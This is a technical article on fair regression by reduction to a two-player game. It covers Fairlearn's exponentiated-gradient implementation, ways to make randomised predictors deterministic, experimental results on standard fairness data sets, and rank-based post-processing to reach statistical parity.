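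These models were linear, so the experiment doesn't test the case without guarantees. Another experiment in the paper trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits in four differently corrupted data sets, aiming for a low error on the worst of them. Ordinary training on all four gave a worst test error of 1.92%. Drawing at random from 100 models saved during the game gave 2.15%, while the best mix of the same models gave 1.67%. Gradient descent had found good models, but the random draw also included many weaker ones.

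The relabelling heuristics divide the work similarly, since the trainer minimises a smooth squared distance while the opponent counts true shares. But the proxy-Lagrangian theorem does not cover them, for two reasons. The targets jump as the multipliers change, so the trainer's objective is not a weighted sum of fixed substitutes. Exponentiated gradient (EG) also does not guarantee the opponent low swap regret.

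### What Fairlearn computes

The worked example in Fairlearn's user guide uses gradient-boosted trees as the oracle. Fairlearn's source file *exponentiated_gradient.py*, in a version from around release 0.5.0 (November 2020), shows how the program proceeds. The current documentation lists the same settings and defaults as that version.

The program's certificate consists of $U$, computed from a candidate predictor's loss and violations, and $D$, computed by calling the oracle at the candidate multipliers. The rest of the program only chooses which candidates to test, so it affects speed but not validity. With an exact oracle, the certificate holds on the training data for any candidate. If boosted trees replace the exact oracle, $U$ is still correct, but the reported gap only indicates progress.

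The multiplier cap is $B=1/\texttt{eps}$, which is 100 with the default of 0.01. Before release 0.5.0, the same `eps` also set the constraint's limit. According to the release notes, Fairlearn's *v0.5.0*, it now controls only the excess beyond that limit, and a BGL cap has its own argument, `upper_bound`. The documentation still promises a violation of at most 2(`eps` + `best_gap`), where `best_gap` is the smallest suboptimality the run achieved. That formula fits the old double role. For BGL with losses between 0 and 1, the general bound now gives a group loss of at most

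$$\texttt{upper\_bound}+\texttt{eps}\,(1+2\,\texttt{best\_gap}).$$

For two groups, $B=100$ and $\nu=0.01$, the convergence theorem would require up to 440 million rounds, so it gives no assurance at the default limit of 50. If the gap never falls below the threshold, the program returns the mixture with the smallest gap it found. It also lacks the final BGL check, so it returns a predictor even when the caps cannot be met. A modeller should therefore check both the gap and the group losses. For example, a gap of 0.05 allows the loss to be 0.10 above the optimum, a bound of little use if typical losses are around 0.02.

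If the user sets no threshold, the program uses a constant times the standard error of the first predictor's average absolute error. The rationale is that optimising beyond the precision of the data has little benefit. But the formula uses absolute errors even when the modeller has chosen squared loss. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the absolute errors have a standard deviation of about 0.060 and the squared errors one of about 0.014, so the threshold is roughly four times as loose as intended. This affects when the program stops but doesn't affect whether the reported gap is correct.

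The program divides the default learning rate of 2.0 by $B$, so with the default $B$ the actual rate is 0.02. At increasingly long intervals, the program checks whether the best gap from EG has fallen enough since the last check, and reduces the rate if it hasn't. In the two-predictor example, with its single cap on group b, the multiplier would start at 50 and the score would fall by only 0.002 per round. EG alone would take more than 2,500 rounds to get the multiplier below 0.6, and in 50 rounds the oracle would return only $f_2$.

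The small optimisation over the predictors found so far makes up for this. It is a linear program that Fairlearn solves from the second round on. For BGL with predictors $f_1,\dots,f_m$, it chooses their probabilities $q_i$ and an excess $v\ge0$ to solve

$$\min_{q,\,v}\ \sum_iq_i\,\mathrm{loss}(f_i)+Bv\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_iq_i\,\mathrm{loss}_a(f_i)\le\zeta_a+v\ \text{ for every group } a.$$

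The solution also gives the matching multipliers. With only $f_2$ available, the multiplier is zero because $f_2$ is below the cap. Testing this pair requires an oracle call with the multiplier set to zero, which is plain training and returns $f_1$. The next linear program includes both predictors and finds their equal mix.

The linear program's pair is always an exact equilibrium among the predictors already collected. Only the new oracle call tests the pair against the rest of the family, so its certificate is valid only because of that call. The program then compares the pair's gap with that of the EG average and keeps the smaller one, which is safe because both gaps are valid certificates when the oracle is exact.

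Fairlearn's loss functions can make even a perfect solver inexact. Its squared loss clips predictions to the permitted range before evaluating them, while ordinary least squares does not. In an example from the user guide, the outcome is 0.9 and the prediction is 1.3. The unclipped squared error is 0.16, but with a range from 0 to 1 the loss is only 0.01, so the training routine works much harder on this person than the game requires. (This loss also omits the factor of one half, so a cap of 0.03 on half the squared error becomes 0.06.)

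The absolute loss needs a training routine that minimises absolute error, and Fairlearn leaves the choice of routine to the user. Suppose three people with identical features have outcomes of 0, 0 and 1. Least squares predicts 1/3, which has an average absolute error of 0.44, while predicting 0 gives 0.33. Using least squares with the absolute loss therefore gives an oracle error of 0.11 before any fairness constraint is applied.

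Fairlearn's user guide lists BGL as the only constraint type available for regression, so SP is not supported. As of late July 2026, the newest version on piwheels, a Python package repository for the Raspberry Pi, was 0.14.0, released on 7 June. Its change list, *v0.14.0*, lists nothing new for the reductions.

A programmer could still use the library's classification constraints to enforce SP when the loss is absolute error. These constraints can require parity within each value of a "control feature". The programmer would copy each person's record once per threshold, label a copy yes if the outcome reaches that threshold, and use the threshold as the control feature. Parity within each threshold is then SP on the grid. The error rate is the share of thresholds that separate the prediction from the outcome, which approximates the absolute error. However, the programmer would also have to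 write a training routine that compares a single score with every threshold.

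## Does the final predictor have to be random?

Under bounded group loss (BGL), the final predictor usually doesn't have to be random. Averaging the predictors' scores gives each person one fixed score, and if the loss is convex in the prediction, this doesn't raise any group's loss. Under statistical parity (SP), the same averaging can destroy parity, and the other ways of removing the randomness all have drawbacks.

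### The objection and the reply

With a random predictor, two applicants with the same record can get different scores, and so can one applicant who applies twice. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, add that random models are hard to debug and test, and can't be used in some settings. For example, if a spam filter has a 99% chance of stopping each copy of a message, a spammer who sends a few hundred copies will probably get one through.

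Using a random predictor repeatedly can also undo parity. In the admissions example, choosing between the exact and the shifted predictor by coin toss gave a gap of 0.125. Suppose everyone reapplies until they get the higher of their two possible scores. Group 1 then has scores of 0.4 and 0.8, and group 2 has 0.3 and 0.7. At a cut-off of 0.75, half of group 1 qualifies and nobody in group 2 does, so the gap is back to 0.25.

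The main reply is that randomising improves accuracy. The same coin toss had half the loss of the best single predictor at that slack. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives a starker example with yes-or-no decisions and exact parity. Everyone in group A has the same features, and three quarters of them have a positive outcome. Group D is the same size and has equal numbers of two kinds of people. Half of the first kind have a positive outcome, and none of the second kind do.

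A deterministic rule has to accept all of group A or none of it, so under parity it must do the same in group D, and it is wrong 50% of the time. A randomised rule can accept half of group A by coin toss and, in group D, accept everyone of the better kind and no one else, which makes it wrong 37.5% of the time. The lowest possible error without parity is 25%, so randomising halves the error that parity adds. However, only people in group A are subject to a coin toss.

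*Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) connects the advantage of randomising to ties, where many people share exactly the same probability of a positive outcome. But that analysis allows any decision rule. If the modeller restricts the family of predictors, as the reduction does, randomising can help even without ties.

Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta also mention that people often accept a lottery if they consider the mechanism fair. That defence is strongest when the participants have equal claims. It is harder to justify a lottery to an applicant when a coin toss selected the less accurate of two models.

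### Averaging the predictions under BGL

Let $\bar f$ be the predictor that gives each person the average of the scores in the mix, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\bar f(x)=\sum_fQ(f)\,f(x).$$

If $\ell(y,u)$ is convex in $u$, Jensen's inequality says that the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses:

$$\ell\big(y,\bar f(x)\big)\le\sum_fQ(f)\,\ell\big(y,f(x)\big).$$

This holds for each person separately, so it also holds on average within any group:

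$$\mathrm{loss}_a(\bar f)\le\mathrm{loss}_a(Q)\quad\text{for every group } a.$$

The overall loss cannot rise either. If $Q$ meets the caps, $\bar f$ therefore meets them too, both on the training data and in the population, and every BGL guarantee for $Q$ also holds for $\bar f$. Agarwal and colleagues' two example losses, half the squared error and the rescaled log loss, are both convex in this sense.

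For half the squared error, the improvement has an exact size:

$$\mathrm{loss}_a(Q)-\mathrm{loss}_a(\bar f)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}_{f\sim Q}f(X)\mid A=a\big].$$

In the admissions example, the exact and shifted scores differ by 0.1 for every student, so the coin toss gives each score a variance of 0.0025. Averaging the two scores lowers the loss by half this variance, from 0.0025 to 0.00125. A modeller can use this formula in reverse to measure how much the random draw matters to each group.

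Replacing a random predictor with its average score is guaranteed not to increase the loss only if the loss is convex. For example, a non-convex loss might equal the absolute error up to 0.2 and stay at 0.2 for larger errors. If the outcome is 0.5, choosing between scores of 0.5 and 0.9 by coin toss gives an average loss of 0.1, while predicting their average, 0.7, gives a loss of 0.2.

Whether $\bar f$ belongs to the original family depends on the model:

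- The average of linear functions is linear, with averaged coefficients. This may fail if the program clips scores to the range from 0 to 1.
- For logistic regression, averaging the scores $f(x)$ gives another logistic model, while averaging the probabilities generally does not.
- The average of several tree ensembles is a larger ensemble, which belongs to the family if the modeller has set no limit on the number of trees.
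- The average output of several neural networks generally requires a larger network. Averaging their parameters does something else, and Jensen's inequality covers it only if the loss is convex in the parameters.

If the family contains all its averages, randomising doesn't help under BGL, because some single predictor is as good as the best mix. Otherwise, the inequality still holds, but using $\bar f$ requires storing all the models and running each of them for every applicant. However, $\bar f$ may have a lower loss than any mix from the family that meets the caps.

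### Why averaging can break parity

Parity concerns the distribution of scores, and averaging predictors changes that distribution wherever they disagree. Suppose two predictors give only scores of 0 and 1, and they agree on everyone in group a but disagree on everyone in group b.

| | Half of group a | Other half of group a | Half of group b | Other half of group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
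| $f_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each predictor gives a 1 to half of each group, so both predictors, and any random mix of them, satisfy SP exactly. Their equal average violates SP, because a cut-off of 0.6 admits half of group a and nobody from group b, while a cut-off of 0.4 admits half of group a and all of group b.

Jensen's inequality doesn't apply because the indicator $\mathbf 1\{u\ge z\}$ is not convex in $u$. Averaging preserves each group's mean score, which is 0.5 for both groups here. The averaged predictor is therefore still uncorrelated with group membership, which is the weaker condition that earlier methods enforced.

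In the admissions example, replacing the coin toss between the exact and shifted scores with their average gives scores of 0.35 and 0.75 in group 1 and 0.25 and 0.65 in group 2. This halves the loss but doubles the largest gap from 0.125 to 0.25.

Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta tested averaging on six regression data sets. They divided the range of predictions into ten bins and required the protected group's share in each bin to be within 0.01 of the whole population's share. Their training method produced mixes of four to eight linear models. They report that averaging "fails on four of the datasets". Those four are the ones where its squared error differed most from that of the mix, but by Jensen's inequality the average must have the lower error.

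The main concern with averaging is its effect on fairness. On Wikipedia comments, where the models predicted toxicity, averaging changed the fairness measure by 0.09 on test data, nine times the permitted gap. Choosing a model for each comment with a hash function (explained below) changed it by 0.01. On the other five data sets, the two methods' changes differed by at most 0.01. Averaging can therefore ruin parity, though it doesn't always, so a modeller has to measure the gaps again afterwards.

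### One model from a grid of multipliers

Every predictor in an exact equilibrium mix is a best response to the equilibrium multipliers, because the trainer, who minimizes the payoff, would drop any predictor with a higher payoff than the others. A modeller can therefore fix the multipliers at the values the algorithm found, call the oracle once more and keep the single model it returns. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) suggests this for classifiers with more than two classes, with the caveat that accuracy may fall or the constraints may be slightly violated.

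The failure can be large, because a predictor can have an equal payoff and still violate a constraint by a lot. In the two-predictor example, the call may return $f_1$, which exceeds group b's cap by 0.10, or $f_2$, which raises the overall loss from 0.22 to 0.28.

In their 2018 paper, Agarwal and colleagues propose grid search when there are few constraints. The program trains one model for each of many multiplier values, and the modeller chooses among the results. For parity of yes-or-no decisions between two groups, the search has to vary only one number, because the adjustments to the two groups' costs, weighted by group size, sum to zero. In their classification experiments, grid search sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data, but it closely matched the randomised classifier on test data.

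The number of training runs grows exponentially with the number of groups. For four groups, the grid has three dimensions under parity and six under equalised odds, which requires equal error rates for each outcome. With 20 values per dimension, that means 8,000 runs for parity and 64 million for equalised odds. Like parity, BGL needs one dimension fewer than there are groups, since only the ratios of the group weights affect training.

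Grid search is infeasible for SP in regression, even with two groups, because each threshold adds a dimension to the grid. With 40 thresholds, trying just two values per dimension would take about a trillion training runs.

### A mix of only a few predictors

A modeller who keeps the randomness can still reduce the number of models. Cotter and colleagues use a linear program like Fairlearn's to choose new probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_T$ for the predictors from all $T$ rounds. The solution gives nonzero probability to at most one more predictor than there are constraints.

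The limit comes from counting equations. The best value of a linear program occurs at a corner of the permitted region, and $T$ independent equations determine a corner in $T$ dimensions. One of them is that the probabilities sum to 1. If $m$ constraints hold with equality, they supply at most $m$ more. At least $T-1-m$ equations remain, and each must have the form $p_t=0$, so at most $m+1$ predictors have positive probability.

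For SP with two groups and 40 thresholds, the general limit is 161 predictors, but 41 are enough. The four constraints at each threshold all restrict the same difference between the groups, so together they contribute at most one independent equation.

In the experiment on the Adult census data that used substitutes only for the trainer, the linear program reduced 100 saved models to three and lowered the test error from 14.4% to 14.2%. In the experiment with corrupted digits, it selected one of the 100 models, so the final predictor happened to be deterministic.

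A small mix is still random, but averaging its predictors takes little computation. Under BGL with a convex loss, a modeller can also choose the weights that directly minimise the averaged predictor's loss, subject to the caps. This is a convex problem that needs no further training, and its solution is at least as good as the average of the linear program's mix.

### Fixing the draw for each applicant

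Another option is to keep the mix but make each person's draw repeatable. A hash function turns an applicant's features into a random-looking number between 0 and 1. In an equal mix of two predictors, a number below 0.5 selects $f_1$ and any other number selects $f_2$. The same features always produce the same number, so identical applicants get the same score.

Each group's share above a threshold stays close to the mix's share if people's features vary enough. If all $n_a$ people in a group have different features, the standard deviation around the mix's share is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n_a})$, or 0.016 for 1,000 people. But people with the same features all get the same draw, so in Agarwal and Deshpande's example, hashing would accept all of group A or none of it. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta prove that no deterministic rule can avoid this kind of error, whose size depends on how many people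 share the features and how random the original decision was for them.

Hashing also treats nearly identical people differently. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) prove in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that hashing can be almost as inconsistent as possible. If a group of similar people all have acceptance probabilities near one half, any two of them get different decisions about half the time. An applicant who understands the system could change a trivial detail to get another chance at acceptance.

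At the other extreme, Wu and colleagues draw one acceptance threshold at random and use it for everybody. This treats similar people as consistently as the original model does, but the overall acceptance rate can be far from the intended one. A university could similarly draw one predictor for the whole year. In the two-predictor example, group b's loss would then be 0.40 in some years and 0.20 in others, and the cap of 0.30 would hold only on average across years.

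Their compromise uses a hash that usually gives similar people the same number. The expected difference between two people's decisions then rises by at most half the distance between the two people, plus a small constant. Someone must first define that distance, which means deciding which people count as similar.

For yes-or-no predictions with limits on group losses, *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives a stronger result. When one answer is clearly better for a common input, its method picks that answer. It fixes the remaining random choices once for each cell of a partition of the inputs. With high probability, the added loss in every group shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of extra examples. Common inputs cause less trouble here than under parity, because the better answer for an input lowers the loss of every group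 that contains that input.

### Arbitrary without being random

A deterministic predictor can still treat people arbitrarily, because its predictions may depend on the random seed used in training. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta credit Nathan Srebro with the observation that replacing a random choice with an arbitrary one is not necessarily an improvement.

Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, measured this by training ten classifiers that differed only in their seeds and then applying fairness methods, including the 2018 reduction. On data from a Brazilian college entrance exam, the average gap in error rates fell from 0.28 to 0.04 in the fair models, and accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But the reduction's scores varied much more between seeds than the ordinary models' scores did for about half of the test-takers, and less for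 the other half.

A constraint can create this variation by ruling out a unique best model. In one of their examples, a single cut-off minimises the error but violates the fairness limit. Two cut-offs then tie for the lowest error among those that meet the limit, and the prediction for anyone who falls between them depends on which one the modeller chooses.

Inconsistent predictions can also affect some groups more than others. On a data set of face photographs, *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) found that the share of people whose predictions differed across models was twice as high among Asian people as in any other racial group. On a credit data set, inconsistency increased when the models had to be equally accurate for each group.

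Long and colleagues reduce the variation by averaging models trained with different seeds. On the exam data, averages of 30 fair models varied no more than single ordinary models. The averages also remained fair in their experiments, but averaging does not guarantee fairness because their constraints, like parity, are not convex.

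## What have experiments shown?

The guarantees are loose and practical oracles are often inexact, so only experiments can show how well the method works on real data. Few experiments cover regression. The 2019 paper still has the most detailed test of statistical parity (SP), and the best evidence on capped group losses comes from tests of a related algorithm.

### Parity on three data sets

Agarwal and colleagues used three data sets that are common in fairness research.

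| Data set | Rows | Outcome to predict | Groups | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 people | Whether someone earns over $50,000 a year | Women, men | Logistic |
| Law School | 20,649 students | Grade average, scaled to 0–1 | White, non-white | Squared |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | Violent crimes per 100,000 people, scaled to 0–1 | Majority white, other | Squared |

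They also drew random samples of 2,000 people from Adult and Law School, which made five data sets in all. They used half of each data set for training and half for testing. On the training half, they ran the algorithm with 40 thresholds and a range of slacks. They kept the predictors that no other predictor beat on both loss and disparity, where disparity means the largest gap at any threshold. They then measured those predictors on the test half.

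The experiments covered all three ways of computing the trainer's best response. The cost-sensitive oracle, which needs a row for every combination of person and threshold, ran only on the three small data sets, with linear models. The least-squares and logistic oracles used both linear models and boosted trees. The trees heavily overfitted the small data sets, so the paper shows tree results only for the two large ones.

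The three baselines were ordinary training without constraints; the zero-correlation method of Johnson and colleagues (2016), for the squared-loss tasks; and the 2018 reduction for classification, run on Adult with the same logistic routines. That reduction enforces parity only at a probability cut-off of one half, but its logistic models also produce scores, which were evaluated at every threshold.

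The regression method substantially reduced disparity on every data set, usually with little increase in test loss. It beat the zero-correlation method on the squared-loss tasks. Within statistical uncertainty, it matched or beat every baseline on every data set except the full Adult data.

Small increases in loss are hard to judge without a scale, because some of these losses could never have risen much. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) reports that a constant prediction, which satisfies parity exactly, has a mean squared error of 0.0101 on a Law School data set of the same size and 0.055 on Communities and Crime. With half the squared error as the loss, perfect parity on Law School therefore never requires a loss above about 0.005, and even a constant prediction would look only slightly worse than a good model. The 2019 paper plots differences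 in loss, but it would be more informative to report what share of the ordinary model's advantage over a constant prediction remains under the constraint.

On Communities and Crime, the loss rose more steeply as the constraint tightened. Part of the difference may come from scale, since the outcome varies much more in that dataset. Parity also raises the loss more when group and outcome are closely related. Agarwal and colleagues see the result as a reason to examine the data on the two kinds of community.

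### Why did the classification method win on Adult?

On the full Adult data, the 2018 reduction did slightly better than the method designed for scores, and the difference was statistically significant. This is surprising, since the reduction controls only a single cut-off. It can happen when the two groups' scores have similarly shaped distributions, because aligning them at one point then nearly aligns them everywhere.

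Agarwal and colleagues attribute the loss to their least-squares and logistic heuristics, which fit each person's best score instead of minimising the actual cost. The experiment can't confirm this. The cost-sensitive oracle, which avoids that shortcut, was impractical on the full data, and on the sample of 2,000, where it did run, the gap between the two reductions was not significant. Across the small data sets, the heuristics also mostly did about as well as the cost-sensitive oracle, though that oracle is itself only approximate.

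On the Adult dataset, the logistic oracle gave better trade-offs than least squares when accuracy was measured by logistic loss. This supports training with the loss of interest when a routine for it is available.

### Running time

The heuristics are much faster. The paper timed one best response on 1,000 Law School students, using a 2.7 GHz processor.

| Oracle | Model | Seconds per call |
|---|---|---|
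| Cost-sensitive classification | Linear | 18.94 |
| Least squares | Linear | 3.48 |
| Least squares | Boosted trees | 3.60 |
| Logistic regression | Linear | 3.62 |
| Logistic regression | Boosted trees | 3.69 |

With two calls per round, 50 rounds would take about 6 minutes with linear least squares and 32 minutes with the cost-sensitive oracle. Computing a frontier of 20 slacks would take about 2 hours with least squares and 10 hours with the cost-sensitive oracle, which is long for a dataset of 1,000 people.

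The choice of model hardly affects the time, although boosted trees normally take far longer to fit than a linear model, so most of the 3.5 seconds probably goes into preparing the new targets. In theory this step needs only a small table of costs, so a more efficient implementation might be much faster. The cost-sensitive oracle has a more basic problem, because with 40 thresholds it must solve a linear program with 40,000 rows of data.

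### Capped group losses

The 2019 paper reports no experiments with bounded group loss (BGL). Its published code covers only statistical parity (SP), and Agarwal and colleagues refer users to Fairlearn for BGL. Diana and colleagues fill much of this gap with regression experiments on both of their algorithms, one for capped losses and one for the minimax solution.

These experiments used linear regression models, for which the oracle is exact. Their version of the Communities and Crime dataset has 133 features and 1,594 communities, grouped by each community's largest racial group. The features include the group labels, so the model can give each group its own baseline but must use the same coefficients for the other features in every group.

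Under ordinary training, communities where white residents were the largest group had a mean squared error of 0.005. The error was highest where black residents were the largest group. The paper gives this error as 0.3, probably a typo for 0.03, since predicting 0.5 for every community would give an error of at most 0.25 if the outcomes lie between 0 and 1. The minimax algorithm raised the weight of the black communities and lowered that of the white ones, and after many rounds the highest group error was slightly under 0.02.

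Three of the groups ended with nearly equal errors, and the white communities ended slightly below them. The white communities' error had therefore risen to roughly three or four times its original value, while the worst group's error had fallen by about a third. The overall error also rose. The paper shows this increase as a curve, but it must be less than 0.015, because the overall error is an average of the group errors and so started at 0.005 or more and ended below 0.02.

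The worst group's error fell gradually during the run, so stopping early would have given a partial improvement with a smaller loss of overall accuracy. Diana and colleagues also ran the capped version with a range of caps between the minimax value and the worst group's original error. The results formed a smooth convex curve, with each further reduction in the worst group's error lowering overall accuracy by more than the one before. The theory predicts this shape for randomised predictors with an exact oracle.

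All these results on Communities and Crime are for the training data. The test on new data used 8,760 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups and a quarter of the records held out. The errors on the held-out hours were nearly identical to the training errors in every season. With about 2,000 hours per season and only 19 features, a linear model is unlikely to overfit much. Neighbouring hours also resemble each other, so if the held-out hours were scattered through the year, the test was easier than predicting a new year would be.

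On the bicycle data, minimax training and equal-error training gave the same errors for spring and summer. Equal-error training raised the errors for autumn and winter to the highest seasonal error under minimax training, without lowering the error for any season. In a similar comparison using yes-or-no predictions on COMPAS, a data set of arrests used for predicting reoffending, equal-error training was worse for every group. It gave each group an error of 0.38 to 0.39, while the highest group error under minimax training was about 0.325.

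Equal-error constraints are also harder to combine with least squares. They can require negative weights on some people. A squared error with a negative weight is not convex, so a standard routine cannot minimise it reliably. Diana and colleagues could make the comparison on the bicycle data only because the weights happened to stay non-negative. Caps on group losses never produce negative weights, which is a practical reason to prefer them.

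### A recent test of the regression version

Recent tests of the 2019 method seem rare. Generali Lince and colleagues, for example, cite it but do not use it as a baseline. *FairReweighing* (Xi and Yu, 2025) does test it, using linear regression on the Law School and Communities and Crime datasets and averaging the results over 20 random splits into equal halves.

The study uses separation as its fairness criterion, which requires that among people with the same true outcome, predictions have the same distribution in every group. Unlike statistical parity, separation always permits a perfect predictor. The main measure is the ratio of a prediction's likelihood in one group to its likelihood in the other, given the true outcome, and the ideal value is 1. The study's own method weights the training examples to make group and outcome independent, then trains the model once.

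| Method | Law School: squared error | Law School: ratio | Crime: squared error | Crime: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.073 | 1.240 | 0.020 | 1.579 |
| 2019 reduction | 0.075 | 1.099 | 0.024 | 1.134 |
| Penalty method of Berk and colleagues (2017) | 0.075 | 1.096 | 0.024 | 1.130 |
| Reweighting by Xi and Yu (neighbour version) | 0.074 | 1.032 | 0.024 | 1.099 |

The reduction lowered the share of variance explained from the ordinary model's 0.526 to 0.522 on Law School, a loss of about 1%, and from 0.626 to 0.548 on Communities and Crime, a loss of about 12%. This measure does not depend on the scale of the outcome, so the steeper trade-off on the crime data seems to be real.

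In the table, pursuing parity moved the predictions towards separation on both data sets, although the two goals can conflict. The table doesn't show that reweighting is the better method for SP, because the reduction was not aimed at separation, as Xi and Yu acknowledge. The penalty method did just as well as the reduction by this measure, so the repeated game brought no visible advantage. Small differences in accuracy mean little, because on Law School the reweighted model had both a higher squared error and a higher share of variance explained than ordinary regression, which would be impossible on a single test set.

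### The wider family in 2026

In more recent experiments on classification, *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* tests the extension to several classes on seven data sets, with logistic regression as the oracle and ten-fold cross-validation. It compares three versions, which enforce parity, equalised odds or both. For each data set, it measures three kinds of unfairness and the F1 score, which combines the share of predictions of a class that are correct with the share of the class's members that the model identifies.

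In 19 of the 21 comparisons, at least one version dominated plain logistic regression, meaning it was no worse on either fairness or F1 and better on at least one. Having three versions to choose from makes this result more likely. Individually, the equalised-odds version was undominated in 18 comparisons and the parity version in 11.

The main exception was Communities and Crime, where the authors had divided the crime rate into bands. The constraint reduced accuracy there, and plain logistic regression remained one of the undominated choices. They suggest that the larger number of classes makes the problem harder. This result is not directly comparable to a regression with 40 thresholds, because their classifier treats the bands as unrelated labels and counts a prediction one band away from the truth as badly as one four bands away. Fair regression uses the order of the scores.

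The study also ran the original reduction on three data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. On Adult, enforcing parity increased the differences between the groups' error rates. The algorithm controls only the kind of fairness in its constraints, so a modeller who cares about several kinds has to measure each of them.

Results also depended on the type of model. With boosted trees, the parity and equalised-odds versions produced more undominated results than any other method, but with random forests a method that resamples the training data did best. The authors suspect that random forests respond too erratically to changes in the weights. Training took about 10 seconds on average for parity or equalised odds, compared with 2 seconds for plain logistic regression. This implies that these runs needed only a handful of rounds, far fewer than the theoretical limits, unless later rounds were much faster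 than ordinary training.

Two other studies point to weaknesses. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) trains classifiers on differentially private synthetic data, artificial records designed to reveal little about any real person. The exponentiated-gradient method improved fairness consistently but only moderately, while grid search over the multipliers did not improve it consistently. Grid search had closely matched the randomised classifier on test data in the 2018 experiments, so the success of grid search may depend on how clean the data are.

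*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses census data on incomes in Alabama. With age as the protected attribute, classical models trained by the reduction had better trade-offs than the paper's own method on two fairness measures based on error rates. But they did much worse when the paper replaced accuracy with the chance that a model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner. The paper's explanation is that the randomised ensembles meet the constraints by sacrificing well-calibrated scores. This is a reason for caution about using the classification reduction to produce scores. The good result on Adult in 2019 came from evaluating the scores of the individual logistic models, so the way a program extracts a score from the ensemble may matter a great deal.

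### What these data sets cannot show

Communities and Crime is the hardest of the three original data sets to interpret. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) points out that each row describes a whole community, so parity between rows is not parity between people. Residents of other races in a majority-white community get the same prediction as their neighbours. The outcome is reported crime, which depends partly on who reports crimes and how the police record them. A predictor can have a low error in every group and still reproduce differences in reporting and recording.

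The groups also differ between studies. The 2019 paper classifies communities by whether most residents are white, and Diana and colleagues classify them by their largest racial group. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) divides the communities by their proportion of African-American residents into groups of 1,032 and 962, while *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* replaces the groups with ten demographic percentages. Numbers from these papers are therefore not comparable, even though the papers use the same data set.

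The Law School dataset also differs between papers. Generali Lince and colleagues use a version with 20,649 students, of whom about 84.6% are white and roughly 3,200 are not. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* uses a version with 22,342 students, of whom only 1,701 are non-white. Both versions include only people who got into law school, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done, and a model for admissions would have the same problem as one for lending.

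Small groups limit what the tests can detect. If the 2019 data have the same 84.6% share of white students, half of the full Law School data contains about 1,600 non-white students. For the share of these students above each threshold, the earlier formula gives a 95% margin of about 0.03 that holds across all thresholds at once. In the sample of 2,000, the test half has about 150 non-white students, and the margin is 0.11. On Communities and Crime, a group of 500 test communities has a margin of 0.06. A test of this size can show that a method removed a large disparity, but not that the remaining gap is below 0.05.

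The data are also old. Communities and Crime combines the 1990 census with crime figures from 1995, and the Law School study dates from 1998. Their age matters little for checking whether the algorithm converges. But how much accuracy a model loses when it is made fair depends on how closely group, features and outcome are related, so a trade-off measured on these data is a poor guide to the one a lender or a university would face today.

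None of these regression experiments has more than four groups, and they don't test the method on many small or overlapping groups, where a few people can get very large weights and the sampling error is greatest. Larger data sets are available. *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) predicts a vital sign for more than 130,000 intensive-care patients, with ethnicity as the protected attribute. If half the data were used for testing, a group making up 2% of the patients would have about 1,300 members in the test set, close to the number of non-white students in the full Law School test.

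## When is correcting predictions after training the better choice?

A modeller who wants exact statistical parity (SP) under squared error, and who may use the group label when scoring new people, can correct an ordinary model's scores after training instead of using the two-player game. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) derived a formula in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* that turns the scores of a model trained once without constraints into the most accurate scores that satisfy parity. Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet independently found a similar result the same year.

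### Matching ranks across groups

The correction has three steps for each person.

1. Find the person's rank $\tau$ within their own group, which is the share of the group with the same score or a lower one.
2. Look up the score $q_a(\tau)$ at that rank in every group $a$.
3. Average these scores, weighting each by the group's share $p_a$ of the population:
$$\text{fair score}=\sum_a p_a\,q_a(\tau).$$

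Suppose 80% of applicants belong to group 1 and 20% to group 2. A perfectly accurate model produces three scores in each group, and a third of the group gets each score.

| Rank within the group | Accurate score in group 1 | Accurate score in group 2 | Fair score in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Middle third | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Top third | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

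Both groups end up with the same three scores, so SP holds at every threshold. Applicants keep their rank within their own group, and the average score of all applicants stays at 0.593. But the correction explicitly uses the group label, so an applicant whom the model scores at 0.60 gets 0.56 in group 1 and 0.84 in group 2.

No other fair scores have a lower squared error, for two reasons. First, whatever common set of scores the groups share, keeping each group in its original order gives the smallest squared error. If the two lowest thirds of group 2 swapped places, their scores would move from 0.30 to 0.56 and from 0.40 to 0.38, and the squared changes would sum to 0.068 instead of 0.032. Second, once the order is fixed, each rank is a separate problem, and the weighted average of the groups' scores at that rank, such as 0.40 and 0.30, minimises the weighted squared error. The resulting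 distribution is called the Wasserstein barycentre of the groups' distributions. It minimises the weighted sum of squared Wasserstein distances to those distributions, where the Wasserstein distance measures how far scores have to move to turn one distribution into another.

When the loss is half the squared error, the correction raises the overall loss by 0.0037. It raises the loss by 0.0009 in group 1 and 0.0149 in group 2. The increase is sixteen times as large in group 2 because that group is a quarter the size of group 1 and its scores move four times as far.

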